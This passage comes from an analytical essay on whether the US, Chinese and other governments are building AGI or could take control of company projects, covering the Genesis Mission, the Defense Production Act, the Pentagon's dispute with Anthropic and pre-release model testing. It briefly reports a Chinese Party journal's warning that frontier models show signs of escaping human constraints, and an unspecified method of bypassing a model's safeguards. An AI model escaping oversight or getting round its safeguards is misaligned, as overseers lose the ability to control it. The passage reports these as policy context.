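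A model excellent at predicting how a fusion plasma behaves may be useless at writing a contract, so success at this kind of training wouldn't necessarily lead to AGI. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has also been training a language model for scientists, AuroraGPT, but on a much smaller scale than the leading companies.

The laboratories turn to the same suppliers as the Pentagon for models with general ability. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to work on Genesis. Earlier that year OpenAI had agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The Genesis Mission therefore uses companies' frontier models as well as training specialised models. Hegseth also told the Pentagon to use the Genesis platform.

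The department's machines could in principle do more. In October 2025 the department announced plans for Solstice, a system at Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which Nvidia and Oracle would help build. If each chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s. That is about a seventh of what OpenAI was using in December 2025, but probably enough to train a model as good as the best of early 2025. If the government changed its mind, it would have some computing power to start with, although it would have to take the machine away from the scientists it was meant for.

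### The Super Intelligence Office

On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office. To anyone who knows the term from Bostrom's book, the new name sounds like a project to build superintelligence.

The Pentagon's "Super Intelligence Office" takes its name from Trump's September 29 order that federal agencies replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the order gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI. A program that sorts invoices could therefore count as super intelligence. The Treasury and the departments of State, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs have also renamed their chief AI officers, but the new titles don't show that these departments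 are building superhuman AI.

The Pentagon would almost certainly have changed the name whether or not it was aiming at AGI, because the president had told it to. The likelihood ratio, as used for companies, is therefore very close to 1, and the renaming should hardly change anyone's estimate.

Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, as saying that its mission was to harness "sovereign Super Intelligence". The word "sovereign" is one reason to take the name more seriously, because it might suggest models that the state owns. But the same announcement said that existing programmes, requests for bids and partnerships with companies would continue without interruption. Before the change, the CDAO described its approach as "rapidly harnessing advanced private sector AI", and the office still mainly supplies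 AI tools to troops.

The office has become less open since then. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that its new website names only Stanley and his deputy, while earlier versions listed other officials too. The Pentagon wouldn't say who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that commanders use to follow a battle and choose targets. An anonymous source told Vincent that the programme's director had left that post and that several other senior jobs were empty. Unfilled jobs and a hurried website redesign are simpler explanations for the lack of information about staff than a hidden new project, though that is possible too.

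### Whom the government hires

In his January memo, Hegseth told every part of the department to use special hiring and pay rules to recruit technical staff for AI jobs, and to submit a hiring plan within 60 days. He didn't set a hiring target or ask for researchers who could train frontier models.

The Pentagon would have had trouble setting a target, because it doesn't know how many AI workers it already has. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department work out who belonged to its AI workforce. The department planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. As of September 2025, it had given the GAO no further update.

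The GAO found that the Pentagon division responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Two months later, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. The council meant to coordinate this work didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

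The ten posts are for staff who write guidance, check risks and help others test their systems, not for people who build AI, so filling them all wouldn't bring the Pentagon any closer to AGI. But the vacancies suggest that the department would struggle to supervise a powerful system, whoever built it.

The people the Pentagon recruits for AI mostly work on deploying it. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as hoping that Stanley's team, which includes recruits from the private sector, would be a "magnet" for others in the technology industry. The team's first task was to define a measure of how fast the department deploys AI. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*, reports that the task force, led by two captains, sends technical experts to units such as the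 82nd Airborne Division to help them use the GenAI.mil software.

The most impressive recruits have been part-time. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product, and Bob McGrew, its former head of research. McGrew knows how to run a frontier AI laboratory, but the Army recruited him as an adviser. If the Army had wanted its own laboratory, it would have needed him and many of his former colleagues full time.

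In December 2025, the administration announced a larger scheme, the US Tech Force, which covers the whole federal government. It planned to hire about 1,000 engineers and other specialists, many early in their careers, for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. They could greatly improve a department's software, but the pay is far too low to attract many leading AI researchers.

The national laboratories have a much stronger scientific workforce. The Energy Department says about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff could contribute to Genesis. Most of them are experts in fields such as physics, chemistry and materials rather than AI, and the laboratories hire AI specialists largely to work alongside them. These scientists might adapt quickly to a government AGI project, as physicists did when they joined AI companies.

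Harrigan's amendment shows that he did not assume the Pentagon already had much expertise in AI. It would have required at least half of the technical staff working on AGI preparedness to have a graduate education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. It also proposed keeping staff's skills up to date by sending them to AI companies for at least 90 days at a time, although a department with a secret frontier laboratory could presumably have trained them there.

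### Preparing for AGI or buying it

Beall thinks the Pentagon should do much more to prepare. In May 2025 he said the country had perhaps 1,000 days, or until early 2028. He co-founded Gladstone AI with Jeremie and Edouard Harris, so his agreement with them about the danger isn't independent evidence.

He starts by arguing that other countries might attack before anyone has AGI. A government that believes the first country to build it will gain a permanent advantage might bomb data centres, sabotage training runs or assassinate leading researchers while it still can. The US military would then have to defend AI companies even if it didn't want to build AGI itself.

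He grouped his proposals under three headings. He would protect American AI by tightening controls on chips and strengthening security at the companies. He would promote its use by cutting the delays that keep AI from soldiers and intelligence officers. He would prepare for AGI by having the government test the companies' models in secret for dangerous abilities and watch for early signs of foreign projects. He also wanted alignment research to get as much funding as the Manhattan Project did.

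Beall distinguished competing with China for economic and military power from racing it to superintelligence. He thought nobody could win that race because nobody knew how to control a superintelligence. He therefore wanted the United States to compete hard with China while negotiating a treaty on AGI. Competing makes the treaty harder to negotiate, because each new military use of AI gives China another reason to distrust the talks. He also said that Chinese breakthroughs had "erased our lead", although the best Chinese models are still some months behind.

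He saw nationalisation as a last resort. He thought a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might become necessary if AGI threatened the constitutional order or gave someone too much power. His main proposals don't depend on this, because a department can guard data centres, run war games and test models without training one.

The strongest argument for buying AI models is speed. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, a military that receives each new model 30 days after its release will have one with a time horizon about 17 percent shorter than the newest model's. A government-built model a year behind would have a horizon a tenth as long. Building it would also cost the government billions of dollars, and soldiers might not want to use it. If the government buys instead, it can spend that money on the secure networks, military data and training that companies won't provide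 on their own.

Hegseth's aims also depend more on how widely the military uses AI than on who invents it. He told senators that he wanted to integrate it at "every potential echelon", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. If an army's advantage comes from thousands of units using a good model well, owning the best model matters less.

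Even with better procurement, the Pentagon could have the newest model on sale and still be far behind its supplier. The 30 days begin when a company releases a model to the public, but a company might build AGI and use it internally for months first. Beall's proposal for "radical transparency" between the companies and the government is meant to close this gap. If officials could see the strongest unreleased models, the Pentagon could prepare for AGI without building it, provided that the companies told the government everything it needed to know.

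## Whether China and other governments are trying to build it

Many Americans who want their government to build AGI fear that China's government will build it first. China's leaders clearly want a strong AI industry, but it is much less clear whether they are aiming at AGI. People who read the same official documents have reached opposite conclusions.

### Two readings of Beijing

Johnson (2025) argued in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that China's government is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under what officials call the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards for testing models. It expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. Johnson also quoted Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who said in 2025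 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence.

Wu's remark is better evidence about Alibaba than about the Communist Party. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has the same reason as American companies to make AGI sound close.

State-backed institutes are stronger evidence, because they spend public money on work they call AGI. *Memos to the President*, from SCSP, an American group that wants several AGI programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, names two in Beijing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) does basic research and trains researchers. In 2021 it announced WuDao 2.0, a model with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) relies more on cognitive science and neuroscience. Its director, Zhu Songchun, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020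 to set it up. In 2024 it showed a simulated child called Tong Tong, meant to behave like a three- or four-year-old.

Neither institute now has a model that competes with those of Chinese companies. BAAI's people may have mattered more than its models, since Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, had worked on WuDao. The institutes show that part of the Chinese state pays for AGI research, as DARPA sometimes has, but they don't show that AGI is a national priority.

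*Wuhan's AI Development*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes AGI as a goal that DeepSeek shares with other Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government. It also suggests that ever-larger models may not be the best route to AGI. If so, Americans who judge China's progress by its chips could miss a project that takes another route. So far, though, the Chinese models closest to the frontier are large language models much like the American ones.

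Sceptics point to what most of the money and planning is for. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) argues that Chinese policymakers care far more about getting existing AI into wide use ("diffusion") than about AGI. The Wire China makes a similar case, and notes that fear of losing a race to AGI is prominent among American policy experts although China doesn't appear to be in one.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic points out that before ChatGPT the Chinese government spent only about $300 million on a much-publicised AI "megaproject", and divided it among dozens of small research projects. That total is less than a sixth of what DARPA promised for AI Next. The believer answers that the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, stressed the development of AGI in April 2023. This is good evidence that China's leaders had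 considered AGI, but one sentence from a meeting doesn't show how much they would spend on it.

### What the official texts ask for

The dispute also depends on how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. *Tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the term may mean a machine that matches people at most intellectual work or just a model with many uses. When Beijing's city government published measures to promote *tongyong* AI in May 2023, most of them concerned computing power, training data and uses for large models, so a city plan that names general AI may be aimed at building better chatbots.

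| Text | Main aims | Is AGI named? |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | World-leading AI by 2030, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan | The term appears once in a list of theories to research |
| "AI Plus" policy, 2025 | AI throughout the economy, with over 90 percent adoption of smart devices and agents by 2030 | No |
| Five-year plan, 2026–2030 | Self-reliance in chips and wide use of AI | Yes, as something to explore |
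| Planning agency, November 2026 | An AI law, safety standards and reporting of incidents | Not in the reported remarks |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Human control and international cooperation | No, but it warns of an "intelligence explosion" |

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the 2017 plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates the disputed term as "common AI data models and theories", which does not sound like AGI. The term appears in one entry in a list of eight research areas. The State Council was more ambitious elsewhere in the plan, where it wanted human-machine systems whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It also wanted the market to dominate, with companies choosing their own technical approaches.

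The State Council's "AI Plus" policy (2025) is the best documentary evidence for those who doubt that China is trying to build strong AI. It sets out how to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation, and its targets measure how many people and firms use AI, not how capable the models are. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the policy's central idea as restructuring the economy and society through AI applications.

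But a government can want both wide use of AI and AGI. Johnson argues that Beijing is combining the two. This is plausible, because the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic fund their research partly by selling products. The State Council also asked for research into new model designs and for very large computing clusters, which an AGI project would need. Its policy is good evidence that Beijing puts adoption first, but it doesn't show as clearly that Beijing is uninterested in AGI.

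The five-year plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, comes closest to naming AGI as an aim. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, describes the government as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese sentence, reproduced in the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium thinks "exploring" may mean Beijing isn't convinced that scaling up current models is the only route, or doesn't want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

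A commenter under the LessWrong post argued that even a short reference could matter, because five-year plans usually affect which provincial leaders win promotion and so can direct public money in a way that the 2017 plan didn't. The original poster noted, however, that AGI gets less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. Local officials who want promotion could also satisfy the plan by relabelling existing projects.

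The rest of the plan supports a cautious reading. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) examined the plan's 30 mentions of AI and found that the emphasis had moved from frontier research towards productive use. The planners reserve "unconventional measures" for chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other technologies in which China depends on foreigners, and AGI isn't among them. They do want to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but they list it under brain science, alongside treatments for brain diseases. The project resembles the brain-inspired programmes DARPA funded, which didn't lead to a frontier model.

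The plan calls for feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" AI computing clusters. Companies could use such clusters to serve customers, but a state that later decided to build AGI could also train it on them.

### Warnings from the planning agency and the Party

On November 3, 2026, officials of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, explained how they would carry out the plan. *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs* (Zhou Yifei, 2026) reports that they promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Companies would have to disclose risks and report accidents and security flaws. The agency would also support "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under looser rules. It had already chosen 136 flagship projects for applying new technology.

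Caixin's *China Will Accelerate Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that China still has no single national law on AI. The new rules would cover companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to ifeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). If these companies do report dangerous incidents, officials will learn more about the most capable Chinese models, which would help them intervene later. But the agency's stated reasons were safety, jobs and growth.

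The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further on November 16. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an author writing as Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so the warning was probably deliberate.

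Only two months earlier, Beijing had dismissed similar American warnings as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). The essay may reflect a change of mind among some officials. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, LessWrong, 2026) cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a new policy.

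In the essay, Qing Yuan calls for AI to remain under human control, but also for more technical help for poorer countries and an end to export controls. Qing Yuan doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The essay is evidence that people close to the Party understand why AGI might be dangerous. That knowledge could make leaders more careful, or persuade them not to let the United States build AGI alone.

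Another official journal had published a very different view of AI in June. In *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?* (2026), Yang Jianlei described AI as a new tool of production and wrote that people don't really want to develop a separate "mind". A government that thought this way would care more about robots in factories than about AGI. Yang also admitted that Chinese researchers were good at improving established methods but weaker at inventing new ones. If that is right, China has a better chance of building AGI if improving today's models is enough than if a new idea is needed.

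Company leaders are less restrained. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception.

### What the state gives and withholds

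The Chinese state spends heavily on technology, but private companies pay for much of the work on frontier models. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). A month later, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years.

Public money can still matter a lot to a smaller developer. In March 2025, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu reportedly agreed to invest about $250 million in Zhipu. State-backed institutions also joined DeepSeek's fundraising in October 2026.

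The government's chip policy has probably slowed these companies down. In its *China Bulletin* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that Chinese leaders have pressed AI laboratories to use domestic hardware. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025 after official encouragement, ran into repeated technical problems and went back to Nvidia's.

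A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably have let its best developers use the best chips they could get. China's leaders may have accepted a delay because they expect a long contest and don't trust the United States to keep selling chips. Their policy is consistent with wanting AGI eventually, but hard to reconcile with rushing to build it. More public money can't quickly end the delay, because Chinese chipmakers still have to learn how to make better chips.

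The Chinese state has more influence over where researchers can go than over where they work. The five-year plan includes more university places in AI and a new immigration system for skilled foreigners. The "AI Plus" policy encourages companies to retain researchers by offering shares and stock options, so officials evidently expect many of the best people to work in business.

In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand over their passports. Such limits may prevent leaks, but they also give Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to come home. China has reportedly restricted travel by experts in rare-earth metals too, so the limits aren't specific to AGI.

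The Party also has direct ways to influence companies. Many large private firms have a Party committee, although its power over research varies and is hard for outsiders to judge. A state-backed investor owns 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Developers must register public chatbots with the authorities and make sure the chatbots' answers respect "core socialist values". These rules give officials a great deal of power over what a chatbot can say, but much less over how its developer makes it more intelligent.

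### When a company's AGI would be the state's

If BIGAI built AGI, it would clearly be a government project, because the state backs the institute and set it up for that purpose. If Z.ai built it, the shares that some cities own in the company wouldn't make it a government project unless those cities had directed the work. Similarly, Amazon's minority stake in Anthropic doesn't make Claude an Amazon project.

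Government control is harder to judge, since it means the power to make at least half of the important decisions. Suppose there are ten such decisions in building and using an AGI, including which chips to buy, how to design the model, how much to spend, whom to hire, when to release it and whether to publish its weights. Chinese officials seem to strongly influence perhaps three: which chips to buy, what the public version may say and whether senior staff can travel. On that rough count, the companies still control their own projects.

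But Chinese officials could take many more of these decisions at short notice. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to begin. If unused power counts as control, the state would control almost any AGI trained in China. By the same standard, the US government would have some control over American models, since it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them in June 2026.

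It is fairer to say that the state helped to build AGI first only if officials were directing the work before the company finished training the system. If they stepped in afterwards, a company built it and the state took control. So far, the evidence for a Chinese company coming first is much better than the evidence for a Chinese government project.

### Other governments

None of the other governments often mentioned in this debate trains a model near the frontier. Most pay for computers, subsidise companies or invest in American developers.

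The European Union wants shared computing power, and *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) describes its €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories". The European Commission planned to build up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, all five would provide about 1.25 million H100 equivalents, or 70 percent of what OpenAI used in December 2025. Many companies and universities would have to share them, and OpenAI will have far more computing power by the time the gigafactories open.

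The Commission has also offered time on European supercomputers to a team that will train an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Zhou. The European project is modest compared with what Chinese companies already do, although a smaller model can be better than a larger one.

The United Kingdom has concentrated on research computers and testing other organisations' models. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which give it about 0.3 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The UK AI Security Institute examines frontier models for dangerous abilities but doesn't train them. Britain also has trouble attracting private data centres. Zhou reports that OpenAI paused a project in north-east England in April 2026 because of expensive electricity and unfavourable regulation.

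The United Arab Emirates came closer to the frontier than any of the others. In September 2023, Abu Dhabi's state-owned Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the best open-weight models. It was weaker than GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier, and the institute hasn't kept up since. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so the emirate could own part of the first AGI without building it. Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain is building data centres and Arabic-language models.

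Japan subsidises computing power for domestic developers and reportedly plans to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a large Japanese model, with SoftBank among the companies involved. South Korea has run a contest since 2025 in which the government gives chips and data to competing teams and regularly eliminates some of them. The government wants the winners to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. That could make South Korea less dependent on American and Chinese companies, but the plan is to stay close behind whoever builds AGI first.

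## Whether a government could take over a project or hide one

The US government could let Anthropic, OpenAI or Google train the first AGI and then take charge of the system, as Bostrom and Aschenbrenner expected, because all three are American companies. Britain and South Korea would have to train a frontier model themselves or rely on somebody else's. A large state might also try to build AGI in secret, and its public plans and budgets would then be a poor guide to what it was doing.

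### Degrees of control

A company that trained the first AGI could keep its staff, shares and profits and still come under government control if a state could make at least half of the important decisions about the system.

Suppose, as in the rough count for China, that there are ten such decisions. Five are about development: the model's design, its training data, the amount of compute, the staff and the timing of training runs. Five are about deployment: the release date, the users, the permitted uses, the security and whether to publish the weights. The table uses this list to compare a state's main methods. The counts are only illustrative, since some decisions matter far more than others.

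| Method | What the state can decide | Decisions out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | What it buys for itself | 0 |
| Voluntary access before release | Nothing directly, though officials can ask for changes or a delay | 0–1 |
| Export controls | Which foreigners may use a model, and sometimes whether anyone may | 1–3 |
| Compelled contracts | Whether a company must supply the state, and on what terms | 1–3 |
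| Allocation of chips | Who can train a frontier model at all | 2 directly, perhaps most through bargaining |
| Nationalisation | Everything, if the staff cooperate | 10 |

A state could therefore reach five without owning anything, but probably only by controlling the supply of chips or by combining several weaker methods.

### The Defense Production Act

The American law most often mentioned in this context is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that its main powers of compulsion vary greatly in scope and in how often presidents use them.

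The government regularly uses the Act to put its orders ahead of other customers'. For AI, this would mean getting Anthropic's ordinary product before anyone else. Nobody seriously disputes this power, but it gives the government no say in how a company designs its models.

The Act also lets the president make a company accept a contract. He can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper. Presidents have hardly used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, so judges have had few chances to define its limits.

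Lawyers disagree about whether the president can demand a product that a company doesn't already make. Some federal agencies think he can, but Baker replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to give him that power. The regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also become reluctant to find vast powers in vague laws.

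This became a practical question in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government could argue that Claude without the bans is the same product, since the weights don't change, while Anthropic could argue that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, but he says the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

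Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Courts might consider the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, but the law behind it was weaker than the Defense Production Act. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech if judges accept that training a model involves editorial choices. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that either demand would be unprecedented.

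The allocation power matters most for AGI because it might apply to chips. In a footnote to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the president could reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the effect could resemble nationalisation. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Reserving that much computing power would also take it away from millions of paying customers.

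Outright seizure has less support in law. The 1950 Act originally allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 without Congress's permission, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. A president who wanted to nationalise Anthropic would therefore probably need a new law. The government would also owe the shareholders compensation, which at Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion would be about a fifth of annual federal spending. Researchers could still resign after the government seized the weights and chips.

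These limits may matter less in an emergency than in court. Refusing an order under the Act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. If officials copied the model's weights in the meantime, a later ruling might not restore the company's control.

It isn't clear whether all of these powers are still in force. According to Rozenshtein, the Act's latest extension was due to end in September 2026. In October the administration announced that it would use money under the Act to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. This suggests that the Act's funding powers survived, but it is weaker evidence that its powers of compulsion did.

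### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The dispute that led to the threat began in autumn 2025. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude if it wanted a place on GenAI.mil, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

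On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the bans. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that the government can't do without it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Lawfare noted that by then the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic had to fight the designation in two courts.

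The courts disagreed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported that in April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one version of the designation while the case continued. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the other version. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them and had conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

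On September 25 the Washington court upheld the version of the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic that it was reviewing, by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down in the middle of a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

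None of this gave the government control of Anthropic. The designation lets the Pentagon refuse a supplier, as any customer can, and put pressure on it. Government lawyers conceded in the San Francisco case that contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. If Anthropic had given in, officials would have gained control over one of the ten decisions, which uses to permit, and only for the government's own copies.

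The outcome also suggests that a government is unlikely to gain control of a whole AGI project without compulsion, since pressure failed to change even two terms of a contract. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, yet it kept both bans and still sold shares to the public at an enormous valuation.

### Access before release

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed an executive order proposing a broader arrangement.

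The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design secret tests of how good models are at hacking. The director of the NSA would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

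The order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security, a website on law and security, argued that the order couldn't have done so, because Trump would have needed an existing law or a new one from Congress. The order therefore formally moves none of the ten decisions to the state. But it does give officials early knowledge of what a company has built, which a takeover would require.

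Ten days later, on June 12, the administration used a different law and sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers that night.

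In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair process set out in law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic restored Fable 5 and the other suspended model on July 1.

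This was the strongest intervention of the year. For 19 days the government decided who could use the models and, in effect, whether Anthropic could sell them. Barring foreign employees also affected development, since some of Anthropic's researchers couldn't work with its best models. The government therefore made perhaps three decisions out of ten, while Anthropic still chose how to design and train its next model.

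OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On June 26 it confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The events of June support this view, because a company that has seen a rival lose its two best products overnight has a strong reason to agree to the framework. But licensing the release of a model is different from directing how a company builds it.

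### The September accord

On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Under its terms, as Basu (2026) sums them up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, companies should press ahead, be optimistic and police themselves.

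On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The accord scores zero on the list of ten decisions, because the companies hire the auditors and keep control of their models. An auditor who found something alarming might give officials a reason to intervene, but only if the findings reached them.

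Even when its control peaked in June, the US government held about three decisions in ten at one company. That is about as many as Chinese officials seem to hold over Chinese developers, although American companies can challenge their government in court. The June directive also showed how fast a state can act. A company might need months to train an AGI, but the government could within a single evening take over the decision about who uses it. A state that wants control therefore has little reason to take over a project early, unless it distrusts the company's security or fears that the model will be dangerous before its release.

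### The cryptography precedent

Some people doubt that a powerful state would leave AGI to companies, and suspect that an intelligence agency is already ahead of them. Around 2012 a forum contributor who had read about the NSA's new data centre in Utah argued that the agency was much more likely than MIRI to build the first AGI, because it had billions of dollars, thousands of mathematicians and a duty to stay ahead in computing. Another argument is that a secret laboratory can read everyone else's papers without publishing its own, so it should always know more than the public.

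GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret until 1997. The technique lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and it now protects most internet traffic. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle, and his GCHQ colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. American academics discovered the same methods a few years later and became famous for them because GCHQ's work was still secret.

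A forum commenter who had worked in cryptography went further and said the NSA was 20 to 30 years ahead of public research. The known cases suggest its lead was sometimes long but usually much shorter than that.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Lead |
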